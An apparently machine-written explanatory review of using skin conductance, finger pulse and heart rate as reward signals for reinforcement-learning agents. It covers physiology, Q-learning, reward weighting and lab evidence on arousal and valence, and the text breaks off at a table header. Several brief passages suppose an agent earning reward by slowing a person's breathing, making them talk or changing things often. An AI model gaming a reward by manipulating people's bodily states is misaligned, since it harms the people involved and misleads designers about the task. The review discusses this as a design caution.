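# Skin conductance, pulse and other bodily arousal signals as rewards for learning agents

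## The bodily signals and how an agent uses a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a number called the reward after each action, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The designer usually computes the reward from the task itself, such as the score in a game or the speed of a car. In a small body of research, part of the reward comes instead from a person's bodily arousal, measured by the sweat on the skin, the strength of the pulse at the finger or the heart rate.

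McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had people drive a simulated car through a maze with an optical pulse sensor on one finger. In one recording, the driver turns sharply to avoid an obstacle and hits a wall. The driver's pulse wave shrinks for about fifteen seconds, starting before the impact. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the height of the pulse from the driver's view of the road, then gave a driving program more reward for scenes where the network predicted a large pulse. This reward pushes the program away from the kind of scene that made human drivers tense.

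Bodily signals are appealing as rewards because crashes are rare and come at the end of a chain of mistakes, while the body often reacts earlier and also reacts to near misses. Whether this helps an agent depends on what each signal measures and how quickly it changes.

### The two branches of the autonomic nervous system

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and gut involuntarily. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action. In the "fight or flight" response to a threat, the heart beats faster and more evenly, blood moves away from the fingers and toes, and the sweat glands open. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart through the vagus nerve and dominates at rest.

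The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches can rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions, and people differ in which pattern they show to the same stimulus (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024, *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*). Physiologists since Walter Cannon have often described the branches as moving in opposite directions. That pattern is common in laboratory stress tasks, but the paper rejects it as a general rule. A signal controlled by one branch is therefore easier to interpret than a signal influenced by both. Skin conductance is the clearest case of control by one branch, and heart rate is the clearest case of control by both.

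### Skin conductance

Sweat conducts electricity. In *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*, Posada-Quintero and Chon (2020) describe the standard model, in which the sweat ducts act like variable resistors wired in parallel. Current passes more easily as more ducts fill and as sweat rises higher in them. A typical device applies a small constant voltage across two silver/silver-chloride electrodes, measures the current and divides it by the voltage to get the conductance in microsiemens (µS). At 0.2 volts, a current of one microampere means a conductance of 5 µS.

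The palms and soles are the best sites for measuring skin conductance because their sweat glands are dense and respond more to psychological events than to heat. Only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system controls these glands. Researchers once doubted this because the nerve fibres involved release acetylcholine, the usual messenger of the parasympathetic branch. However, in simultaneous recordings from the nerves and the skin, bursts of sympathetic activity correlated highly with the size of the rises in conductance, which supports purely sympathetic control.

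The recording gives two measures. The skin conductance level (SCL) is the slow-moving baseline, which researchers usually average over time. The skin conductance response (SCR) is a brief rise and fall on top of it. When an event causes a response, the response typically starts 1 to 5 seconds later and takes another 0.5 to 5 seconds to peak, so the peak can come 1.5 to 10 seconds after the event. Responses also occur with no identifiable cause. What counts as a response is partly convention. Posada-Quintero and Chon give a usual minimum of 0.04 or 0.05 µS, while *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) cites thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04 µS, so two laboratories could count different numbers of responses in the same recording.

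Many studies outside the laboratory use wristbands. According to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, the most common models take four samples a second, and fingers or palms generally give a better signal but require more intrusive equipment. Heat is probably a bigger problem than the sampling rate. Sweating is among the body's first responses to a warm room, whereas four samples a second can capture most of the signal's variation at rest, which is slower than one cycle in six seconds. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* identifies physical effort and habituation as further influences. Habituation matters particularly for a learning agent because, if people sweat less at the tenth alarm than at the first, the reward for the same action changes with repetition.

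### Pulse amplitude

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures blood volume with light. A small lamp, typically infrared, shines into the skin, and a sensor beside it picks up the returning light. Each heartbeat sends a pulse of blood through the tissue and produces one wave in the signal. The spacing of the waves gives the pulse rate. *Innovative Multi-Site Photoplethysmography Analysis for Quantifying Pulse Amplitude and Timing Variability Characteristics* defines pulse amplitude as the height of a wave from its foot to its peak.

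Pulse amplitude reflects arousal because sympathetic nerves narrow the small arteries of the skin, so less blood enters the finger at each beat and the wave shrinks. The finger is a good site because sympathetic control of skin vessels is stronger at the body's periphery than at its core. Budidha and Kyriacou (2019), in *Photoplethysmography for Quantitative Assessment of Sympathetic Nerve Activity (SNA) During Cold Stress*, set out to measure that difference by comparing both index fingers with the ear canal while volunteers held one hand in ice water. Udhayakumar, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement of stress-induced sympathetic nervous activity using multi-wavelength PPG*, estimated sympathetic arousal from pulse height in 32 healthy people, using cold and a hand-grip exercise as stressors. Both studies support the link from sympathetic nerves to the finger pulse, but they used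 physical stressors, so they provide little evidence about fear or excitement.

Pulse amplitude can be measured at every heartbeat, slightly more than once a second at rest, so it updates much faster than skin conductance level. However, it has no natural unit, and Quigley and colleagues point out that it changes with tissue thickness and sensor pressure on the skin. This makes it hard to compare people, or even two sessions with one person. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled the amplitudes to run from 0 to 1 across a whole recording, so a value of 0.3 is low only relative to the rest of that driver's recording.

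The pulse signal also contains slower waves, which Allen, Nitzan and Chen, in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, trace to breathing, spontaneous changes in vessel width, autonomic activity and temperature regulation. Quigley and colleagues warn that a cold brain-scanner room can narrow the vessels enough to weaken or lose the signal, and suggest putting a blanket over the sensor. A reward computed from pulse amplitude alone therefore can't distinguish a cold hand from a driver's fear.

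### Heart rate and heart rate variability

The heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, a cluster of pacemaker cells in the heart wall. Electrodes on the chest or limbs record it best, as an electrocardiogram (ECG), where each beat appears as a sharp spike called the R wave. A PPG sensor can also time the beats, but less precisely, because its waves have rounded peaks and movement disturbs them. The heart period is the time between beats in milliseconds, and heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the heart period.

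The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches both act on the heart's pacemaker node. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest, whose heart period would be 600 ms, or 100 beats per minute, without any nerve input. Slight sympathetic activity shortens the period by 35 ms and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280 ms, giving 845 ms, or 71 beats per minute. The parasympathetic branch therefore has the larger effect at rest. A rise in heart rate may come from less parasympathetic activity, more sympathetic activity, or both, and heart rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Standing up and physical effort also raise heart rate.

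The branches also differ in speed. Parasympathetic activity changes the timing of the same beat or the next one. Quigley and colleagues give a delay of around 1.7 seconds for sympathetic activity, whereas *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) gives more than 5 seconds. The shorter figure may describe the start of a slow response and the longer one its full development. Either way, a heart-rate reward partly reflects what happened several seconds ago.

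Heart rate variability (HRV) is the amount by which the intervals themselves vary. The simplest measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats. Another common one, RMSSD, looks only at the change from each interval to the next:

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(HP_{i+1}-HP_i)^2}$$

where $HP_i$ is the $i$-th heart period and $N$ the number of periods. For intervals of 800, 850, 810 and 860 ms the successive changes are 50, −40 and 50, and RMSSD comes to about 47 ms. Both measures are in milliseconds. The usual short recording lasts five minutes, and clinical recordings run for 24 hours. Shaffer and Ginsberg list proposals to compute RMSSD from as little as 10 seconds, but call such very short recordings controversial stand-ins for five-minute ones. An agent that acts every second could hardly link a five-minute average to any single action.

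RMSSD mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch, since only that branch can change the heartbeat quickly enough to follow the rhythm of breathing. SDNN reflects both branches. Slower or deeper breathing increases HRV, so an agent rewarded for high HRV could earn the reward by slowing a person's breathing, whether or not the person felt calmer. Some researchers have used the ratio of slow to fast variation, the LF/HF ratio, as an index of sympathetic against parasympathetic activity. Shaffer and Ginsberg still accepted in 2017 that it might be useful under controlled conditions. Quigley and colleagues recommend against it, because both branches contribute to the slow variation and because the ratio wrongly assumes that one branch becomes less active as the other becomes more active.

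### Arousal and valence

Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. A person can be in any combination of the two. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while contentment and gloom can both be low in arousal.

Skin conductance measures arousal. *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection* repeats a common description of it as a "window on the arousal dimension of emotion". The physiology of the sweat gland and the finger artery doesn't indicate valence, which is whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Heart rate and HRV are no better, and Quigley and colleagues conclude that neither maps one-to-one onto any psychological state. This is the central difficulty for an agent, since a reward has to separate good outcomes from bad ones.

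### How an agent learns from a reward

At each moment the agent is in a state, for instance the current camera image from a car. It takes an action, such as a steering angle, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The world then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less. The quantity to maximise from time $t$ onwards is

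$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Q-learning is one standard method of finding such a policy. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

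$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $b$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\alpha$ sets how far each observation shifts the estimate. The agent usually picks the action with the highest $Q$, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. McDuff and Kapoor used a deep Q-network, in which a neural network estimates $Q$ because there are too many possible camera images to list in a table.

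Rewards can be sparse or dense. A car that receives 10 points for reaching the exit of a maze, and nothing before, has a sparse reward. It may wander for a long time before it scores, and even then it has little information about which of its many turns helped. A reward for speed at every instant is dense. Bodily signals are also dense, which is the main argument for using them, but the delays described above weaken that argument. If a skin conductance response peaks six seconds after an event and the agent acts ten times a second, the agent has taken sixty more actions by the time of the peak. Unless the designer corrects for this lag, the update will link the reward to the wrong action.

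The learning rule works the same way whatever process produces the number $r$. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress this in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, and they also separate the reward from the measure of success. In their experiment, a simulated animal lives on a small grid with two boxes of food, and success is the total amount it eats. They tried 54,000 reward functions, including ones that could favour playing with the boxes, and scored each by how much the animal ate after learning from it. An agent that learns from an arousal reward should likewise be judged by the standard its designer cares about, not by how much arousal reward it collects.

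The task reward, or extrinsic reward, is the reward for the job itself, such as speed or reaching the exit. An intrinsic reward does not depend on the particular task, and the designer adds it to the task reward; a reward for curiosity is the classic example. The border is blurry. Barto and colleagues reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside, since even the reward of food depends on how hungry the animal is, and they describe a continuum instead. A shaping reward is an extra reward whose purpose is to speed up learning of the task. The same arousal reward can fill both roles. McDuff and Kapoor present theirs as independent of the task and also hope that it will make learning faster. They mix it with the task reward in a weighted sum:

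$$\hat r=\lambda r+(1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\tilde r$ the arousal reward and $\lambda$ a weight from 0 to 1. Some invented numbers show what the weight does. Suppose a fast, tense route scores 0.9 on the task and 0.2 on calm, and a slower one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the fast route wins, 0.76 to 0.66. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the slow route wins, 0.75 to 0.55.

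### From a bodily signal to a reward

The most direct method is to read the signal live from a person whom the agent affects. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues did this in virtual reality for people with a fear of spiders. Their agent changes the attributes of a virtual spider while a sensor records the viewer's skin conductance level. The reward depends on how that reading compares with a desired level, which in practice a therapist would choose. The purpose is for the agent to learn about the individual viewer. This is slow, because the agent begins with random changes and each reward takes some seconds of the viewer's attention.

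A reward model lets an agent learn without anyone attached to a sensor. Researchers record people once, train a network to predict the signal from what the person was seeing, and use its predictions to reward the agent. McDuff and Kapoor's driving program learned this way. It can crash thousands of times without frightening anyone, but its reward is only an estimate of a human reaction, and that estimate may be poor in parts of the maze unlike any the drivers saw.

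In other designs, a model first translates the signals into a named state, such as anxiety or liking, and the agent's reward depends on that state. One could, for example, train a classifier on recordings that people had labelled "anxious" or "calm". Of the three methods, only this one tries to recover valence, and it succeeds only as far as the translation is correct. It can also be applied to a live reading. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues use a partial version of this method. They treat skin conductance level as anxiety because it correlated strongly with patients' reported anxiety in earlier virtual-reality therapy studies.

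The designer must also decide whether the agent should lower arousal, raise it or hold it at a target. Let $a$ be arousal on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower arousal, for instance in a car meant to drive cautiously, the reward can be $1-a$. McDuff and Kapoor's predicted pulse amplitude has the same effect, because it is large when the driver is calm. To raise arousal, for instance in a game meant to thrill, the reward can be $a$. To hold arousal at a target $a^*$, a simple choice is $1-|a-a^*|$, which is highest at the target and falls off on both sides. Exposure therapy needs this form. A patient who fears spiders, for example, learns nothing from a spider that provokes no anxiety, and panic may end the session.

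None of these formulas includes valence, which is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. If a car's reward is $1-a$, a passenger's delight lowers it as much as equally arousing dread. Likewise, a game whose reward is $a$ gets the same reward for distress as for equally arousing fun. In the spider study, the setting gives some indication of valence, because a person with arachnophobia who sweats more at a larger spider probably finds it unpleasant.

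## Laboratory experiments on what arousal signals mean

In a typical laboratory study, an experimenter frightens people and then measures changes in their skin conductance or pulse. An arousal reward requires working backwards from the measurement to what the person felt. Cacioppo and Tassinary (1990), in *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals*, warned psychologists against treating the two directions as the same. Alarm raises skin conductance, but other states may raise it too, so a rise does not by itself show that a person is alarmed.

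### Working back from a rise in skin conductance

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a person is alarmed 5% of the time, pleased 15% of the time and in a neutral state the remaining 80%. Skin conductance rises in 80% of the alarmed moments, 60% of the pleased ones and 10% of the neutral ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a rise means alarm:

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{rise})=\frac{0.80\times0.05}{0.80\times0.05+0.60\times0.15+0.10\times0.80}=\frac{0.04}{0.21}\approx 0.19$$

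| State | Share of the time | Chance of a rise | Share of all rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | 5% | 80% | 19% |
| Pleased | 15% | 60% | 43% |
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 38% |

So four out of five rises in the signal occur without alarm, even though the signal catches four out of five alarms. Its specificity, meaning how reliably it points to one psychological state and no other, is low. Neutral moments seldom produce a rise, but there are many of them, and pleased moments, though rarer, produce rises almost as often as alarmed ones do.

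Better equipment would reduce only the rises that occur in neutral states. If a perfect sensor removed all of them, alarm would account for 0.04 of the remaining 0.13, or about 31%, and pleasure would account for the rest.

Knowing the setting helps much more. If a patient in a therapy session for fear of spiders is alarmed 30% of the time, neutral 70% and never pleased, and the chances of a rise in each state are the same as before, 77% of rises now mean alarm. Only the mix of states differs between the two examples, so a designer can't check a signal in a clinic and then assume that it means the same thing in a car.

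Cacioppo and Tassinary classified the relations between psychological states and bodily responses by how many of each are involved. One-to-one relations are convenient but rare. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* illustrates the more usual many-to-many relation with attention, which slows the heart and can also trigger a skin conductance response. Relaxation slows the heart too. *Mining the Gaps* makes the same criticism of research on sexual arousal. People may experience sexual arousal as one thing, but it involves the sympathetic nerves, blood flow, hormones and several brain regions, which work at different speeds.

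Several signals together can support a better inference than one. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* makes this point about patterns that a theory specifies in advance, though it still calls the resulting inference conditional. To continue the invented example, suppose that the heart also slows in 70% of the alarmed moments that show a rise in skin conductance, 40% of the pleased ones and 30% of the neutral ones. Alarm would then account for 32% of the moments with both changes, compared with 19% of all moments with a rise in skin conductance. This improvement depends on the heart responding differently to alarm and pleasure, which can be tested.

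### What skin and heart do when people look at pictures

Peter Lang, Margaret Bradley and colleagues developed the standard test, which uses their International Affective Picture System, a library of photographs that large groups of people have rated for valence (pleasantness) and arousal on scales from 1 to 9. The library lets an experimenter vary valence while keeping arousal roughly the same. *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation* used 18 pleasant pictures (such as erotica), 18 unpleasant ones (such as mutilated bodies) and 18 neutral ones. The pleasant pictures averaged 6.3 for valence and 5.8 for arousal, the unpleasant ones 1.9 and 6.6, and the neutral ones 5.4 and 3.3. Skin conductance should separate the pleasant set from the unpleasant one if it measures valence, and both from the neutral set if it measures arousal.

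Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993), in *Looking at Pictures*, showed people such photographs for six seconds each while recording skin conductance, heart rate and the activity of two facial muscles. Skin conductance correlated with the arousal ratings at about 0.8. That figure comes from averages over many viewers, which smooth out most of the noise, so a single reading from one person is likely to be a much weaker guide to arousal.

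Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues (2001), in *Emotion and Motivation I*, repeated the approach with a wider range of picture content. Pictures of threat, violent death and erotica produced the largest skin conductance responses, and viewers also rated them as the most arousing.

*Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, a later experiment, shows the same U shape more directly. It compared five kinds of picture: erotic couples, romantic couples, neutral people, threat scenes and mutilated bodies. Skin conductance changed least for neutral people and more towards both ends of the list. Once differences between viewers were set aside, picture content explained about 19% of the variation, which is a solid effect for psychology. Mutilated bodies had a larger effect than erotic couples, but this does not show that skin conductance reflects valence, because unpleasant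 pictures in such sets are often slightly more arousing too, as in the ratings above.

Heart rate looks more promising at first because it may distinguish unpleasant experiences from pleasant ones, as a reward designer would want. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, follows Bradley and colleagues in grouping skin conductance and pupil size with arousal, and heart rate, facial muscles and the startle reflex with valence. When a person sees a picture, their heart typically slows, speeds up and slows again. According to *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System (IAPS) around the World*, one study found that the second slowing was greater after unpleasant pictures than after pleasant ones, whether the pleasant pictures were relaxing or exciting.

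This pattern doesn't hold up very well across studies. The same review describes another experiment in which picture content made no difference to adults' heart rate, and a third in which older adults' hearts slowed less than younger adults' did. Erotic material is a particular problem because it can also slow the heart. In *Distinct Emotional and Cardiac Responses to Audio Erotica between Genders*, heart rate fell by an average of 2.13 beats a minute for erotic stimuli, 0.93 for neutral ones and 0.44 for happy ones, and the size of the change did not depend on how much pleasure or shame people reported. Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues had also found the strongest slowing for erotica, threat and violent death. A slower heart is therefore not a sign of displeasure, although heart rate does seem to differ on average between some unpleasant pictures and some pleasant ones.

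Unpleasant, arousing pictures can slow the heart, although the "fight or flight" response speeds it up. *Freeze for action* links this slowing to freezing, the stillness of an animal that has noticed a predator. When people view such pictures while standing on a force-measuring platform, they sway less and their hearts slow at the same time. Their skin conductance still rises, so both branches of the autonomic nervous system are active at once.

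The heart tends to speed up when a person prepares to move, as a driver does before swerving. The same danger can therefore slow the heart while a person is only watching, as when viewing pictures, and speed it up once they act. *Stretch-Induced Muscle Responses Under Threat Versus Safety* describes an intermediate case, in which people made reaching movements during threatening and safe periods. Skin conductance responses were larger under threat, but the slowing of the heart did not differ, so also measuring heart rate would have contributed little in that experiment.

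In *Looking at Pictures*, facial muscle activity was the best sign of valence. The muscle that draws the brows together was more active when people viewed unpleasant pictures, and the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth was more active when they viewed pleasant ones. The autonomic nervous system does not control these muscles, so a designer trying to tell whether an aroused person is enjoying themselves would probably do better to add a facial measurement than a second autonomic one.

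### Causes other than emotion

The 10% chance of a rise in neutral moments may be too low, which would make the signal look more informative than it is. Besides physical effort and heat, several other things can cause a rise, and they matter for an agent because its own actions can produce them.

Talking can raise skin conductance in several ways. It changes the rhythm of breathing, and a single deep breath can trigger a skin conductance response. It also takes mental effort and often brings social concerns, such as worry about the listener's opinion. An agent that asks questions could raise its user's skin conductance just by making the user answer.

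New or unexpected events also trigger what physiologists call an orienting response, in which the person turns towards the event, the heart slows briefly and skin conductance rises. This happens even if the event is neither good nor bad. The response weakens as the event repeats, so an agent rewarded for raising skin conductance might do well by changing things often, whatever it changes them to.

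Attention has a similar effect, and in picture experiments it is hard to separate from emotion. In the picture-size study, shrinking or blurring the photographs reduced the difference in skin conductance between emotional and neutral contents, and shrinking reduced it more. A person watching a simulated crash on a small screen may therefore give a weaker signal than one watching it on a large screen, even though the crash is equally serious.

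*Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* stresses that bodily responses evolved to prepare the body for activity, not to inform observers about a state of mind. The action a person is about to take may shape the response as much as the emotion does, or more.

Experimenters control for movement, warmth and speech by including a control condition that matches the emotional one in all three. The choice of control matters a lot. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) found that studies comparing an emotional task with a neutral task gave systematically different results from studies comparing it with rest, so they could not combine the two kinds in one analysis. A live system usually has only a resting baseline, recorded before the session starts, so it can easily mistake the effects of any activity for the effects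 of an emotion.

### Do emotions have their own bodily patterns?

Even if no single signal identifies an emotion, a combination might. Fear could have one pattern of heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and sweating, and joy another. A reward model could then learn to infer valence from these patterns. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether emotions have such distinct patterns.

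*Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) reviews 134 publications on 16 emotions and tabulates the usual direction of each measure's response for each emotion. It concludes that emotions have considerably distinct patterns of bodily response, provided one looks at subtypes. For example, it separates disgust at contamination, such as rotten food, from disgust at injury and blood.

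Siegel and colleagues tested the same idea with a meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of effects and gives larger studies more weight. They contrast two hypotheses. The "fingerprint" hypothesis is that instances of anger share a bodily pattern that differs from fear's, with limited variation around it. The "population" hypothesis is that anger is a collection of varied instances, and the body does whatever the situation requires. For example, shouting in anger and freezing in anger need different support from the heart and lungs.

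They searched for experiments published from 1950 to 2013 in which researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults and reported the change from a resting baseline. From 1,203 records they kept about 200 studies, with 8,443 people and 739 effect sizes. Thirty-five combinations of an emotion and a bodily measure had enough data to interpret. In 22 of these, the average change from baseline was statistically significant, so emotions do affect the body. But the changes overlap between emotions. Anger raised heart rate, cardiac output, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, breathing rate and the number or size of skin conductance responses. Fear also raised heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate and skin conductance responses. Disgust raised skin conductance responses too, by about half a standard deviation.

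Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. In 16 of the 35 combinations, at least a moderate share of the variation between results could not be explained by chance. Differences in method, such as using films rather than imagined scenes, explained little of it.

Siegel and colleagues then trained a classifier on the combined measures, to look for patterns that averages of single measures would miss. It recognised anger fairly often, but it also labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. Clustering programs run without the emotion names produced groups that had almost no relation to those names. Earlier attempts to classify emotions within a single experiment had done better, but their results did not carry over to other experiments. Two experiments that used the same music and films found different patterns separating the emotions.

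The two reviews disagree partly because they counted differently. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig's "usual response" has no numerical definition and that she gave small studies the same weight as large ones. I think these objections weaken her conclusion but don't show that it is false.

Defenders of Kreibig's view can point to subtypes of emotion. If two forms of disgust have opposite effects on the heart, a meta-analysis that combines them will find a weak average effect and a lot of variation, as Siegel and colleagues did. Siegel and colleagues ask in return whether such subtypes are separate emotions or the same emotion in different situations. Dividing emotions more finely brings the fingerprint hypothesis closer to the population hypothesis.

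One weakness of the meta-analysis is that an algorithm had to estimate more than half of the values its classifier needed, because most studies record only a few measures. The population hypothesis is also hard to refute with these data, since it allows for both a classifier that fails and one that succeeds by finding an abstract average. Its two senior authors are Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed the theory that the paper favours, and Karen Quigley, who is also lead author of the heart-rate guidelines. The guidelines' view that heart rate maps onto no single psychological state is therefore not fully independent support for the meta-analysis.

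For arousal rewards, the gaps in the data matter as much as the dispute. Siegel and colleagues found 286 effect sizes for anger but only two for excitement, the state a designer most needs to tell apart from alarm. They did not analyse finger pulse amplitude, the signal McDuff and Kapoor used for their driving reward.

Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) partly filled the first gap with *Autonomic Nervous System Activity During Positive Emotions*, a meta-analysis of 120 articles on 11 pleasant emotions, including excitement, joy and sexual desire. On average, these emotions had little or no effect on the body, though results varied widely. If that is true outside the laboratory, pleasure causes fewer false alarms than the 60% in the invented example. But laboratory pleasures are mostly mild, so people's responses to a funny film clip are a poor guide to their responses to a fast ride.

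*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) questions whether a trained classifier can be evidence for fingerprints at all, because researchers choose the emotion labels and pick stimuli that make the emotions as different as possible. A successful classifier may therefore have learned the experimenters' categories. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020), people going about their daily lives reported what they felt when their heart activity changed without movement. Each person had recurring bodily patterns, but the number of patterns and the feelings that went with them differed between people. This suggests that a reward model trained on one person, in one setting, is more likely to work than a general detector of fear or joy.

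### An empathetic digital human

The ambiguity of skin conductance affects the main result of an experiment that Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025) report in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*. Twenty-three people talked about emotional photographs with a digital human, an animated woman on a screen. In one condition, she gave neutral replies and showed no expression while they spoke. In the other, a program estimated the person's emotion every five seconds from brain waves, skin conductance and pulse, and she mirrored it in her face and replies.

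Skin conductance peaks were higher on average with the empathetic version and rose faster. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that the conversation was more joyful and engaging. This has some support, since more than four in five participants reported better rapport with the empathetic version and liked it more. However, some said afterwards that it made them nervous, and a few called it weird. The researchers acknowledge that nervousness may have contributed to the higher peaks. Speech could also have contributed, if people talked more to a listener that responded to them.

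Heart rate variability was also higher with the empathetic version. The paper links higher variability to lower stress and better control of emotions, which would be consistent with enjoyment. But speaking and breathing also affect variability, so this result is inconclusive.

The study also compared the program's estimates with people's self-reports. Each estimate was either high or low, so guessing would be right about half the time if both were equally common. The table gives the percentage of estimates that matched the self-reports.

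| Signal | Arousal | Valence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin conductance | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| Pulse | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Brain waves | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| All three | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Skin conductance predicted valence barely better than chance, as expected from the picture experiments. Its weak result on arousal is more surprising. This may be partly because the program had learned from 16 other people and was used during live conversation, when people move and speak. An arousal reward in a similar setting would have the same problems.

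### Do people learn from their own arousal?

People seem to manage with these ambiguous signals. If bodily arousal guides their decisions, it might be a reasonable guide for an agent too. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in the somatic marker hypothesis that bodily states help guide human decisions. In his account, when a choice leads to a bad outcome, the brain links the choice to the bodily state that followed. When the choice comes up again, the brain partly recreates that state, and the resulting feeling steers the person away, perhaps before they can explain why. Good outcomes can leave markers as well. The hypothesis later inspired some designers of game-playing agents.

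The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with a loan of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
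| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look attractive at first but lose money in the long run. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) gave the card game to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They recorded skin conductance throughout and stopped the game at intervals to ask the players what they knew about it.

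The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to show skin conductance responses when about to draw from them, before they could say which decks were bad. Three of the ten never worked out the rule but still chose well. The six patients showed no such anticipatory responses, and the three who worked out the rule kept choosing badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge alone is not enough for people to choose well.

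Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate its results and say which one they would choose if they had to stick with it. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices, and players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. If players know which decks are good, their choices can be explained without an unconscious signal.

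The defenders replied in 2005 that the hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. Its central claim is that emotion helps people decide, and they pointed again to the patients who knew the rule and still lost money. This is a fair defense of the hypothesis as a whole, but it gives up the 1997 paper's most striking claim.

The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble changing a learned preference, rather than because they lacked a bodily signal. The bad decks start with several large wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to unlearn this. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, rearranged the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people.

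Tomb, Hauser and colleagues (2002), in *Do Somatic Markers Mediate Decisions on the Gambling Task?*, raised the objection that matters most for arousal rewards. In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger sums, so a response before a bad deck could be a warning or could just reflect how much money is at stake. Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but their anticipatory skin responses were now larger before those decks, following the size of the stakes.

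Damasio, Bechara and Damasio answered that a response before a good deck can be a positive marker, which draws the player towards the deck. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which always allowed for positive markers. But a large skin conductance response can then come before either a choice the person should make or one they should avoid, and the brain would need other information to tell the two apart. A reward based on skin conductance alone lacks that information, so their answer does not help the designer of an agent.

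Two studies tested whether the gambling task requires feedback from the body. North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the task to people with spinal cord injuries, which cut off much of this feedback, and found no impairment. Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) found normal performance in people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the autonomic nerves. Defenders of Damasio's theory can reply that the vagus nerve and hormones offer other routes, or that the brain can simulate a bodily state without producing it, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. But if the brain relies on simulation, an electrode on the finger would miss the signal that guides decisions.

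Some evidence still favours a role for the body. In *Listening to Your Heart*, Dunn, Galton and colleagues (2010) used a different card game and also tested how accurately people could sense their own heartbeats. Those who sensed them well followed their bodily responses more closely when choosing cards, which helped or harmed their choices depending on whether those responses favoured the good decks or the bad ones.

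## What an arousal term does to the behaviour an agent learns

The designer decides how closely a learning agent follows the arousal signal by setting λ in the mixed reward, λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × arousal reward. To show the effect of different weights, this example uses a car that can stand still, drive at moderate speed or drive fast, and does the same thing at every step. The arousal reward is calmness, and all the values are invented.

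| Behaviour | Task reward | Calmness | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
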